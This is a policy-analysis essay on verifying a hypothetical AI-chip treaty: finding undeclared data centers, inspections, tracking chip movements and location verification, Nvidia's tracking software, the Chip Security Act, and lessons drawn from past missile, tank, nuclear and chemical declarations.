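Other sensors help little in a broad search. A training run's heavy data traffic stays inside the building, and the traffic in and out is modest and irregular. Instruments that detect vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions have to be near the site, so Koopmanschap and Barten regard them as a way to confirm a suspicion. They could be most useful for underground sites, which cameras can't see.

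All these limits depend on power use, and newer chips do more computing per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the Omaha site has 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts of power for its computers, or 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. By the third quarter of 2028, Epoch AI projects 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 megawatts, or 0.44 kilowatts each. At that ratio, a 10-megawatt site would hold about 23,000 H100-equivalents. The computing power of the largest cluster that can escape notice is therefore growing, while better algorithms reduce the number of chips a dangerous training run requires.

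### Two tests of the search

The claim that satellites can find sites above 10 megawatts rests mainly on one experiment. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a classifier that recognises data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data center in the sample with a capacity above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that. Those four had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts, and one was a small university cluster.

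Four misses are too few to locate the limit. The sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so it is unclear whether the classifier would recognise a 5-megawatt site. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents depends on this single analysis, which does not establish the smallest detectable site. They also give no false-alarm rate, which a verifier needs before using such a program on a whole country.

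Epoch AI's catalogue is a larger test that uses only public sources. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* started with 13 large American sites, which held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered worldwide, a share it gave as about 15%. Koopmanschap and Barten still used that share in July 2026, although 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as saying it dates from November 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* now covers 96 sites, and by 3 December 2026 the group estimated that it had located 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%.

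This is impressive for a small research group, but 46% is not the chance of finding a secret site, because Epoch AI gets most of its leads from company announcements, news reports, permits and social media, and a secret site would produce few of these. Epoch AI usually turns to satellite images after a written source has narrowed the area. For example, it read that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, searched images of the county for cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. Sometimes the images come first, as when its researchers were looking for one of Meta's sites in Ohio and came across data centers belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

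The other 54% is not necessarily hidden, because the catalogue concentrates on the largest sites, mostly in the United States, and with some exceptions leaves out those that opened before 2024. Its average site has 157 megawatts for computers, about 16 times the limit suggested by Clymer's classifier. Epoch AI warns that many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of computing. The Federation of American Scientists also limits its study to sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may be in existing buildings and lack clear signs. The public evidence is therefore good for sites of 100,000 H100-equivalents that nobody is hiding, but limited for sites of 10,000.

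### Narrowing the list

A search of a whole country turns up mostly false leads. Suppose the imaginary country has 1,000,000 commercial buildings and one secret site, and image analysis wrongly flags one ordinary building in 200. That gives 5,000 false leads. If 2% of those buildings also have a large, steady electricity load, 100 remain. If suppliers have sold data-center equipment to 5% of those, five remain along with the secret site, and inspectors can visit all six.

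Each step may also drop the building they want. If the secret site passes each of the three tests 80% of the time, the chance that it is still on the final list is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

Verifiers should therefore use a missing signal to lower a building's priority, but not to clear it. The arithmetic also assumes that innocent buildings pass each test independently. Koopmanschap and Barten expect images and power records to complement each other in this way, but a bitcoin mine is likely to pass both. Data centers for ordinary computing are even harder to rule out because they also buy the same equipment as AI data centers, and Scher and Thiergart think satellite images are unlikely to distinguish the two.

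Someone has to look inside, or hear from a person who has.

### People who know

A tip from an electrician, a driver, a supplier's accountant or a disillusioned researcher can identify an undeclared site, which image analysis cannot do with certainty. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes secure channels, including anonymous ones, for reporting secret AI projects. Intelligence agencies would identify people and organisations likely to take part, then watch for signs of a project. The paper also suggests sting operations, in which agents pretend to recruit for a covert project and see which researchers accept or which chip owners offer to rent or sell.

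The number of people who know about a site falls with its size, and the chance of a tip falls with it. Suppose that each person has a 0.5% chance of reporting the site in a given year, independently of the others:

chance of at least one report = 1 − 0.995^(number of people)

If each person who knows about an undeclared site independently has a 0.5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 92% with 500 people, 22% with 50, and 2.5% with five. The 0.5% is an assumption. A government could reduce it by choosing people for their loyalty, while protected channels and rewards could raise it. Those measures would help most at medium-sized sites, where the chance of a report is not already close to zero or 100%.

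Interviews let verifiers question people who would not come forward on their own. Inspectors can ask a power engineer which buildings received new connections, or ask technicians separately where they worked last year, and compare the answers with the declaration. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* also proposes lie detection for high-risk researchers and for officials likely to know of covert projects, but says the technology still needs research. Staff can speak freely only if no official from their own government is in the room, so inspectors need a right to private interviews. Some witnesses will also need a safe place to go afterwards.

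A tip is only an allegation, and the informant may be mistaken or have a grudge against the owner. An intelligence agency may be unable to show its evidence without exposing the source. A rival government will not accept such an accusation, but it may accept an international team's photographs of unlisted chips.

### Getting inside

A challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site the state may never have declared, can produce that proof. Baker and colleagues recommend combining such visits with satellite images and open sources. Inspectors can use the images to decide where to go, then resolve on site what the images left unclear. Wasil and colleagues note that the IAEA already uses satellite images to plan its inspections. Inspectors can rule out most look-alikes quickly. In a bitcoin mine, for example, they can open a few machines and see that they contain no AI chips.

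To find undeclared sites, inspectors must have a right of access to every building in the country, including private and military ones. If they can enter only declared sites, a state can keep a cluster from being inspected by not declaring it.

An agreement also needs a way to start an inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's executive council vote to stop it. A similar rule for chips would prevent the United States or China from blocking an inspection of its own territory, so either might refuse to sign.

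How much notice inspectors can give before a visit depends on the size of the site. A cluster of 10,000 H100s fills 1,250 standard servers. Workers removing one server a minute would need about 21 hours, so they could clear the site with a day's notice but not with two hours'. They would also leave behind the cooling plant and the power connection, and inspectors could ask what those were for. A cluster of 100 chips fills only 13 servers, which the same workers could remove in about 13 minutes, so any notice may be too much for a site that small.

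Inspectors at a site need to enter every room, open equipment, and see electricity bills and delivery notes. Baker and colleagues would borrow the IAEA's design information verification, in which inspectors compare a building with its plans to check for hidden rooms. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* applies the same check to declared chip stores, which might secretly be operating as data centers. Inspectors should record the serial numbers of any unlisted chips they find, since manufacturers' records can then identify the last known buyer and perhaps lead to other sites.

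These rights are intrusive, and even governments that aren't cheating have reasons to resist them. An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on security policy, argues that each additional measure of assurance may expose strategically valuable information, while limiting the exposure leaves doubts that opponents of an agreement can use to demand more assurance. Challenge inspections have less of this problem than monitoring of what chips compute, because inspectors only need to find out whether a site has AI chips that the state should have declared. The host can cover unrelated documents and screens. This compromise is harder to apply at a military computing center, because the machines themselves are secret.

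If the state refuses entry, other governments have stronger grounds for suspicion but no proof. If inspectors enter and find nothing, they have ruled out only that building.

### When the state is hiding the site

For their size limits, Koopmanschap and Barten assume that nobody is trying to hide. A determined state can weaken or disguise most of the physical signals, though doing so takes money, reduces speed and means more people have to know. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. The chips likely to remain untraced would be more than enough to fill a site of that size.

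The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sounds more optimistic. Its *Plan A*, published in July 2026, describes a future agreement between the United States and China. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) estimates that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips, mainly because most are in enormous data centers and customer records would lead to the rest. A passage quoted in the comments on the group's *Additional research for Plan A* gives a more detailed estimate, with 80% confidence. If China began a competent effort to divert chips a year before the deal, it could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The group says that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

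The two assessments are close in numbers of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten use a world stock of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, of which 0.1% is about 20,000 and 1.4% is about 280,000. The AI Futures Project is less worried mainly because it calculates that a covert project with the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. An agreement meant to prevent that might still work if a site with 100,000 chips stayed hidden, but one meant to stop anyone from training another model like those of 2026 would fail, since 10,000 chips would be enough to train most of Anthropic's.

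Intelligence agencies might do much better than these estimates suggest. They have sharper images, intercepted messages and informants, and tips have led nuclear inspectors to undeclared sites before. Koopmanschap and Barten say the true lower limit depends on what agencies achieve by combining every method, which is hard to estimate from public information. Agencies keep their methods secret so that targets cannot adapt, and they publicise only some of their successes. They also cannot know how many sites they have missed.

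The nuclear record may also make detection look easier than it would be for AI. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* judges that AI research appears harder to detect than past covert weapons programmes, because it needs relatively few chips, and chips and data centers are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint. Clymer's classifier and Epoch AI's catalogue are public tests of how well outsiders can find data centers, but most of the owners were not hiding them. A government therefore cannot assume that its own agencies, even if much better equipped, would do at least as well against an owner who was hiding one.

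## Keeping the baseline accurate as chips move

Even a perfect baseline describes the chips on a single day. A week later, companies have received new servers, replaced faulty chips, and sold old machines or moved them to other buildings. Inspectors need a reliable first count while these changes are happening, and then a record of every later movement.

### How quickly the stock changes

New deliveries change the stock most. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth of the world's AI computing capacity at 2.6× in the year to mid-2026. The share of the mid-2026 stock that was absent a year earlier is therefore:

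1 − 1/2.6 ≈ 62%

The stock grew slightly faster in 2025, when it tripled, according to Epoch AI. If the imaginary country's stock grew 2.6× a year and its owners retired no chips, its baseline would go out of date as follows.

| Age of the baseline | H100-equivalents added since | Share of the stock missing from the list |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 82,000 | 8% |
| 90 days | 266,000 | 21% |
| 1 year | 1,600,000 | 62% |
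| 2 years | 5,760,000 | 85% |

At this rate, the country would receive an average of 4,400 H100-equivalents a day in the first year. If clerks failed to record 1% of them, the account would be missing 16,000 by the end of the year, more than enough for a hidden cluster of 10,000. The 90-day updates in the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues would be too slow on their own, which is one reason the draft also has inspectors follow new chips from the factory.

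A list of serial numbers goes out of date more slowly than these figures suggest, because each new chip does more computing than the one before. Google's supplier Broadcom shipped about 65% more chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the combined computing power of the chips it shipped doubled. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on Epoch AI's estimates, attributes half of the world's computing power in mid-2026 to one generation of Nvidia chips, Blackwell.

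Older chips change hands. In November 2026, Bloomberg reported finding Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data center. The server maker Gigabyte then confirmed that it had originally shipped the servers to a customer in Malaysia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. A baseline compiled on the day of delivery would have correctly listed the servers in Malaysia, but that location was out of date by the time they were found in Shanghai.

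The end of a lease can also displace chips. The landlord of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company under investigation over suspected smuggling, ended the company's contract at a Malaysian data center in April and reallocated 68.4 megawatts, enough to power roughly 68,000 H100-equivalents, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. If chips filled the space, they needed a new building or a new operator, and either change would make a baseline wrong.

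Repairs replace only about 12 chips a day across all 50 of the imaginary country's sites, but retirement involves more chips. Epoch AI finds that new flagship chips account for most existing Nvidia computing power within three years, so owners soon have many older chips that they may want to sell or scrap.

### Counting chips that can move

A shared cut-off date prevents honest sites from counting a shipment twice or leaving it out, but it doesn't stop a state from moving chips around while inspectors travel. If a single team spends two days at each of the imaginary country's 50 sites, the tour takes 100 days, and the country can exploit that time in at least two ways.

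The declaring party could use 20,000 declared chips at a secret site and truck them back to their declared site just before the team arrives. They would pass attestation because they are the declared chips, with the right serial numbers. Or it could keep 10,000 undeclared chips in a back room at a site the team has not reached, then move them to a site the team has already left. Checking the identifiers on the list would not expose these chips, since they were never declared.

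No single rule prevents all such moves, so an agreement would need several.

| Rule | Gap it closes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One declaration date | Two sites both list a shipment, or both omit it | The state moves chips before the date |
| Standstill on transfers | Chips travel legally between counted and uncounted sites | Staff ignore the standstill |
| Exit monitoring | Staff carry chips out during the standstill | Chips remain at sites that inspectors do not know about |
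| Simultaneous visits | Chips arrive at a site just ahead of the team | Inspectors have too few people |
| Seals | Someone opens a counted rack or box after the team leaves | Nobody returns to check the seal |
| Advance notice of transfers | An operator explains a missing chip as a routine move | The chip leaves as announced but never arrives |
| Minimum holding period | An operator says that a requested chip left yesterday | Operators abuse exceptions for repairs |

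A standstill has to be short because new chips keep arriving during it. At the start of the year, the imaginary country would receive about 2,600 H100-equivalents a day. That would leave 13,000 waiting after five days and about 300,000 after a 100-day tour. Even five days' deliveries would be enough for a dangerous cluster, so new chips should go to a few guarded stores where inspectors can add them to the account before anyone installs them.

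To keep the standstill short, inspectors could close the exits at all 50 sites on the same morning and count the chips afterwards, in any order. If each site has two exits and each exit needs one inspector per shift, covering three shifts takes 300 inspectors. The sites have to be closed within hours of one another, because workers could remove 1,000 chips from a site in about two hours. Closing the exits also stops the country from bringing the 20,000 chips back from the secret site, if inspectors search arriving trucks as well as departing ones.

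Once inspectors have counted a room, they can seal its racks and any doors that staff don't need. A seal can show that someone has been inside, though it cannot keep a determined state out. Ansari argues that hardware checks against states should aim for equipment that reveals tampering, because this is more realistic than equipment nobody can tamper with. Technicians will have to break some seals to make repairs, but an average site needs only about one repair every four days, so they could do this on camera and log the new seal's number.

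After the standstill, notice of transfers lets inspectors distinguish a planned move from a disappearance. Under the 14-day rule in the draft by Scher and colleagues, a chip's absence without notice is itself a violation, unless the state moved the chip in an emergency. Inspectors also have to compare departures with arrivals. If a site reports sending 5,000 chips and the destination receives 4,000, inspectors can use the serial numbers in the notice to look for the missing chips.

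A minimum holding period limits how often a state can use the same chips to fill different gaps. If every chip must stay at a site for 30 days after it arrives, a set of chips needs about four years to pass through all 50 sites, so it could not stay ahead of a 100-day inspection tour. Operators would need an exception for chips that break soon after delivery, but they could still be required to keep the broken chips for inspectors.

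These rules don't cover chips that leave before the declaration date, as Soviet tanks did before the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe. Negotiators could also require each state to list its transfers during the preceding year. Inspectors could then compare that list with carriers' and sellers' records, most of which were created before the state knew what it would have to declare.

### Locating a chip by its reply time

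Inspectors can't watch every exit for years, but they could use location verification for chips that are running. This method estimates a chip's location from how quickly it responds to a landmark, which is a trusted server at a known place.

The landmark sends the chip an attestation challenge over the internet, so that it knows which chip replied, and measures how long the answer takes to arrive. No signal can travel faster than light, so the time sets a maximum distance:

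maximum distance = signal speed × reply time ÷ 2

The formula divides by two because the signal has to go there and back. In optical fibre, light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the answer arrives after 3 milliseconds, the chip is at most:

200 × 3 ÷ 2 = 300 km away

The chip is probably closer, since it takes time to prepare its answer and cables seldom run straight. Suppose a second landmark, 400 kilometres from the first, gets an answer in 2 milliseconds. The chip is then within 200 kilometres of that landmark too, so it must be where the two circles overlap. More landmarks make the overlap smaller.

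A careful verifier would allow for signals faster than those in fibre. Radio waves travel through air at almost 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a state with a chain of radio masts could answer in 3 milliseconds from nearly 450 kilometres away.

The method is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. At $30,000 per H100, the yearly cost would buy about 80 to 420 chips. Engineers have already tested a basic version on H100s.

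Its accuracy is about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Light in fibre covers that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond, so even a slight router delay makes the result less precise. That accuracy is usually enough to tell which country a chip is in, but not which building. Treaty inspectors would have to confirm the building in person, then use reply times to detect if the chip later moved far. For example, if someone took it to a site 200 kilometres from its landmark, the shortest possible reply time over fibre would rise to 2 milliseconds.

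### Slow, false and missing replies

Avellar and Grunewald describe several ways to defeat the measurement. For example, an operator can send the reply by a roundabout route, which makes the chip seem farther away than it is. This can't make a distant chip look close, but it can hide where the chip is. Inspectors can counter this by requiring a reply fast enough to prove that the chip is near its declared site, and treating a slower reply as a discrepancy even if the operator blames the network.

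An operator can also use a private fibre line to answer faster than the ordinary internet would allow, which can mislead verifiers who estimate distance from typical internet delays. Suppose internet traffic usually takes 20 milliseconds to reach a city 1,000 kilometres away and return. A chip 2,000 kilometres away on a direct line can answer in the same time, so a verifier who relies on typical delays would put it in the wrong city. A verifier who uses the formula would conclude only that the chip is within 2,000 kilometres, which is true but less useful. Avellar and Grunewald recommend adding more landmarks close to the declared sites and keeping a registry of where each chip should be, both of which would help.

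Someone who controls a landmark does not need any of these tricks, because they can falsify the measurements directly.

The most serious limit of a baseline is that a chip can respond only when it is running and connected. Avellar and Grunewald warn that the method would miss diversion in transit, because chips in trucks and warehouses cannot respond. A chip that stops responding may have broken, lost power or gone into storage, or it may be running in a secret data center with no outside connection. If 1% of the imaginary country's chips are unresponsive at any time for ordinary reasons, inspectors could not tell from that alone whether those 10,000 chips were in storage or forming a cluster. The agreement would have to limit how long a chip may be unresponsive before the operator must show it to an inspector or answer a random return request.

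Undeclared chips are silent too, if their owners never enrol them, so location verification does little to show that a baseline is complete.

### Nvidia's software

Nvidia already offers software that could do part of this work. Its Fleet Intelligence service began in December 2025 as a voluntary tool for managing data centers. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the service can show where each chip is operating but cannot switch one off. Jacobs thought it unlikely to do much against smuggling because operators could decline to use it.

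Nvidia has since made enrolment harder to decline. Tom's Hardware, relaying a Bloomberg report from November 2026, says that cloud companies in Southeast Asia must enrol to become official Nvidia partners, which brings preferred access to chips. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Customers would use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by BIS, the US export control agency. According to Voltgrid News, Reuters described it as tracking technology meant to stop illegal diversion. Voltgrid News also notes that Nvidia gave no starting date, list of chip models or penalty for refusing.

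The service covers more than 100,000 data-center chips, a tenth of what the imaginary country declares. Broadcom shipped about eight times as many chips for Google in a single quarter as the service covers, and Nvidia's software isn't built to monitor any of them.

The customer installs a small program on its servers that reads each chip's condition and sends the data to a cloud service run by Nvidia. For the identity check, called attestation, the chip signs a description of its own configuration, and a separate Nvidia service compares this with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. Nvidia runs these checks daily or whenever the customer asks. The software can monitor three generations of chips, Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but it supports attestation only on the newer two, which excludes the H100, a Hopper chip. Blackwell made up half of the world's AI computing power in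 mid-2026 and Rubin had barely begun to ship, so roughly half of that computing power was in chips that could not use attestation.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would turn a company's sales condition into law. As introduced in May 2025, it gave the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require location verification on advanced chips before export, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. It also covered re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. A chip sold years earlier would therefore need location verification before its owner could legally resell it abroad, but not if it stayed where it was. Manufacturers would also have to tell the government about credible signs of diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

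The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026. By November, the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, but the Trump administration had not endorsed it (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). On 3 December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to put it in the final defence package (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Congress has not yet passed that package, though it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

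Eastland describes the current requirement as a mechanism for "location tracking or inventory monitoring". The choice matters for a future baseline because location tracking would mostly show that a chip had stayed in a permitted country, whereas inventory monitoring could give inspectors a running list of what each site holds. An industry group that includes Nvidia had earlier objected that chip tracking was untested and possibly infeasible, but that is harder to argue now that Nvidia requires it of some customers.

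Even if the bill becomes law, it would apply only to chips that leave the United States or change hands abroad, so it would not produce a national inventory. It would leave out the large American data centers that a treaty partner would most want to check, and the chips that Huawei makes for the Chinese market.

### Who runs the landmarks

Having an American company check its own chips for an American agency can be useful for export control, but China has little reason to accept that arrangement under a treaty. Nvidia publishes the code for the program that runs on its customers' servers, so they can inspect it, but the pass or fail result comes from a service that Nvidia controls. If that service confirmed that a million chips in Texas were where the United States had declared them, Chinese inspectors would be trusting a company subject to US law. They would also worry about where data on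 China's own chips might go. When Nvidia announced the tracking requirement, it also said that a new national security team, staffed partly by former government officials, would work with the intelligence community.

A supplier also has a commercial interest in the result. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Nvidia had "counted every one" of its chips at Megaspeed, according to Tom's Hardware. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, but its reported imports and Nvidia's catalogue differ by about 50,000 chips, so a rival government would want its own count. The United States would likewise want its own count if Huawei vouched for chips in China.

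The timing method does not depend on Nvidia's cloud. A treaty body could run its own landmarks and hold the information needed to check each chip's signature, or each side could run some of the landmarks. Either way, they would still have to trust the manufacturer with the chips' keys, as in any attestation, so inspectors would need to test some chips in person.

The landmarks also need a safe location. A server close to the chips is on the inspected state's territory, where that state could tamper with it. The other side could put a landmark in its own embassy in the capital, but if a declared site were 500 kilometres away, a fast reply would show only that the chip was within about 500 kilometres of the embassy. A chip at a secret site in the capital's suburbs would pass the same test.

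## What states have disclosed before, and what they disclose about AI chips now

Seals, random samples and timed replies all check a list that the inspected state wrote. No state has yet written one for AI chips, but governments have declared missiles, tanks, plutonium and nerve agents, and later events showed how honest many of those declarations were.

### Missiles

In the strategic arms talks of the early 1970s, Soviet negotiators were so secretive that both sides worked from American estimates of Soviet forces. The Soviet Union also rejected inspections for fear of espionage, so the first SALT agreements relied on each side's own satellites for verification, according to Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*.

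By December 1987 this had changed. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each side had to list every missile, launcher and piece of support equipment, site by site. The State Department's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of the Data Base* gives each site's boundaries and coordinates, and an address for public questions about the site diagrams.

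When the treaty took effect in June 1988, the United States declared 2,332 items at 31 sites and the Soviet Union 5,439 items at 130 sites, according to a history of the inspections published by the Federation of American Scientists. In the National Academies' *Challenges for the 1990s*, an American inspection official counts 133 Soviet sites, so even the participants did not all count sites the same way.

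Inspectors had 60 days to check the lists against what was actually at the sites. After landing in the other country, a team had up to 24 hours to name the site it wanted to inspect. The hosts then had nine hours to take the team there, and the inspection could last up to 24 hours. Each side also sent one team to measure randomly chosen examples of every missile type, so that later teams could recognize each type. American inspectors visited 129 Soviet sites and were posted permanently outside one more, the missile assembly plant at Votkinsk. Together, the two sides recorded 7,681 of the 7,771 declared items, or about 99%, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

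The lists were almost entirely correct, but the Soviet one left out missiles that the United States had expected it to include. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the Soviet Union had moved SS-23 missiles into Czechoslovakia and East Germany in 1984 and 1985. The Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997) puts the total at 72, with 24 each for Czechoslovakia, East Germany and Bulgaria. The United States did not learn of the missiles until 1990, when communist rule in Eastern Europe was collapsing and the East German and Czechoslovak governments began to disclose what they had.

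The Soviet government replied that the transfers came before the treaty and that the recipients had never joined it. The US government called this bad faith. The accusation had some merit, because Soviet negotiators had demanded that West Germany give up its own Pershing missiles, even though those did not belong to the United States. But some American officials thought the Soviet missiles had simply got "lost", according to the Los Angeles Times. The matter was still unresolved in February 1991, when Bush sent Congress a report that dealt with the SS-23s (Bush 1991, *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting the Report on Soviet Noncompliance*).

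The 72 missiles equalled about 4% of the 1,846 the Soviet Union had declared, and they hardly changed the military balance in Europe. The same percentage of the imaginary country's declared chips would be 39,000, enough to perform 10^26 FLOP in about 74 days. A list of transfers during the year before the declaration would not have revealed the missiles, because they had left at least two years earlier. Negotiators who want to find chips that a state has moved to a friendly government should therefore ask for several years of transfers.

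START, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, extended the INF method. In the first data exchange, the United States listed 2,246 deployed missiles and bombers, and the Soviet Union listed 2,500. Each mobile missile had its own identifier, the parties updated their data every six months, and inspectors checked the baseline over 120 days in 1995. The two sides argued for years over details, such as the covers that Russian crews placed over warheads during inspections. But the State Department concluded in 2010 that Russia had kept to the treaty's central limits the whole time it was in force.

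*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* finds no known major failure in the inspection systems of the INF Treaty, START and its successor, New START. That is fair only if the SS-23s don't count as one. The inspections also worked partly because missiles are large. INF inspectors could look inside any container or vehicle big enough to hold the smallest listed item. Chips are so small that the same rule would let inspectors open every drawer and backpack.

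The nine-hour journey could also give the hosts time to move chips. Under the INF Treaty, the hosts had an hour to stop missiles from leaving a site once the visiting team had named it, and a satellite had some chance of seeing a 16-metre missile on the road. At one server a minute, workers could carry 540 servers, containing 4,320 H100s, out of a data center in nine hours and load them into ordinary trucks.

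### Tanks

The closest precedent for declaring chips is the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), because it covered tens of thousands of mobile items that armies kept at hundreds of sites. Twenty-two states agreed to limit their tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. They exchanged lists of what they held and where. The Soviet list contained more than 70,000 items.

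The Soviet declaration would have been much longer two years earlier, because before the signing the Soviet Union moved more than 50,000 tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery pieces east of the Urals, outside the treaty area. This broke no rule. Western satellites could see the equipment, and Soviet officials later gave figures for it. The Soviet Union also reassigned some army divisions to coastal defence and claimed that their equipment was exempt because it now belonged to the navy. Together with the naval infantry's equipment, this came to roughly 3,700 items.

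Other governments refused to ratify the treaty until June 1991, when Moscow agreed to count the disputed naval equipment against its limits and promised to destroy or convert 14,500 of the items beyond the Urals.

A state could move chips outside the scope of a declaration before the cut-off date, much as the Soviet Union moved tanks east of the Urals. It could ship them to a country that has not joined, reassign them to an exempt military agency, or divide them among sites below the size limit. Satellites would be much less help than in 1990, when they could photograph rows of tanks in the open.

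The CFE Treaty also gave states a reason to declare fewer sites. During the first 120 days, the number of inspections a state had to accept was 20% of the number of sites it had declared. Western governments had expected about 1,500 Soviet sites and received a list of roughly 900. A chip agreement could avoid this problem by basing the number of inspections on the number of chips.

Even so, the treaty's members destroyed or converted more than 50,000 items in the years that followed. So a baseline can support real reductions even if one party has moved much of its equipment outside the baseline beforehand, at least when the other parties can see where it went.

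### Nuclear and chemical declarations

South Africa's declaration is the most encouraging. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and sent the IAEA its first list of nuclear material that October. Besides weighing the material, inspectors needed to know whether it was everything South Africa had ever made. They used years of operating records from its enrichment plant to work out how much highly enriched uranium the plant should have produced, then compared the result with the list. The balance test for chips makes the same kind of comparison, using serial numbers instead of uranium. In September 1992 the agency reported that it had found no evidence that the list was incomplete.

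Six months later President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before it joined the treaty. The declared stock already included the uranium from the bombs, though the government had not said what the material had been for. When inspectors returned to examine the former weapons programme, they found the accounts consistent with de Klerk's statement. They could check the declaration because South Africa kept good records and let them go almost anywhere. Inspectors checking AI chips would have the same advantage in a state that has decided to be honest about them, but perhaps not in any other.

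Inspectors found evidence against North Korea's first declaration, made in May 1992. North Korea said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion in 1990. Inspectors took samples from the laboratory and its waste. One form of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so the amount of americium in a sample shows how long ago the plutonium was separated. The results pointed to several separations over at least three years. American satellite photographs also showed two places that appeared to hold undeclared waste, one of them disguised. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect them. North Korea refused, and the next month it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

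The inspectors detected the false declaration within nine months, but North Korea still tested a bomb in 2006. Chips would also provide inspectors with less evidence, because a processor carries no trace of how it was used three years ago that is as reliable as americium.

Iraq had declared its nuclear material long before the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors regularly visited the declared buildings at its main research centre while staff worked on uranium enrichment in other buildings nearby. After the war, the UN Security Council gave Iraq 15 days to declare everything, but its answer left out the enrichment programme. Inspectors then followed up satellite images and a defector's account, and in June 1991 they photographed trucks driving away with the enrichment equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired into the air. Iraq admitted the programme in July. It disclosed more in 1995, when Saddam Hussein's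 son-in-law defected and the government handed over a large store of documents.

Iraq also made the opposite mistake in 1991, when it secretly destroyed chemical and biological weapons without inspectors present and so could never prove how many there had been. Its declaration of December 2002 ran to about 12,000 pages and still left some weapons unaccounted for. The United States took the gaps as evidence of hidden weapons and invaded three months later, but investigators found no stockpiles. If the imaginary country had thrown away 30,000 old chips without a witness, its account would have the same kind of gap. This is a good argument for the rule in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty that broken chips count until someone certifies their destruction.

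Syria's nuclear and chemical declarations were both incomplete. It never told the IAEA about a building in its eastern desert that Israel bombed in September 2007. The United States published photographs of the interior the following April, inspectors found uranium particles in the soil, and in 2011 the agency concluded that the building was very likely a nuclear reactor. In 2013 Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International inspectors oversaw their removal and destruction, but samples from declared sites contained traces of agents that Syria had not declared. After the government fell in December 2024, inspectors had more than 100 other sites to investigate.

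| Case | What the state left out | What exposed it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | 72 missiles given to allies | East European governments | 27 months |
| CFE Treaty | Equipment moved or relabelled before signing | Satellites and Soviet figures | Months |
| South Africa | A past weapons programme | The president's announcement | 17 months |
| North Korea | Several plutonium separations; waste sites | Chemical samples and satellite images | 9 months |
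| Iraq | A secret enrichment programme | A lost war, intelligence, a defector | About 9 years |
| Syria, nuclear | A reactor | Foreign intelligence | About 6 years |
| Syria, chemical | Agents and sites | Samples, then a change of government | 1 to 11 years |

*The delay runs from the declaration, except for Iraq's programme and Syria's reactor, where it runs from the start of the secret work.*

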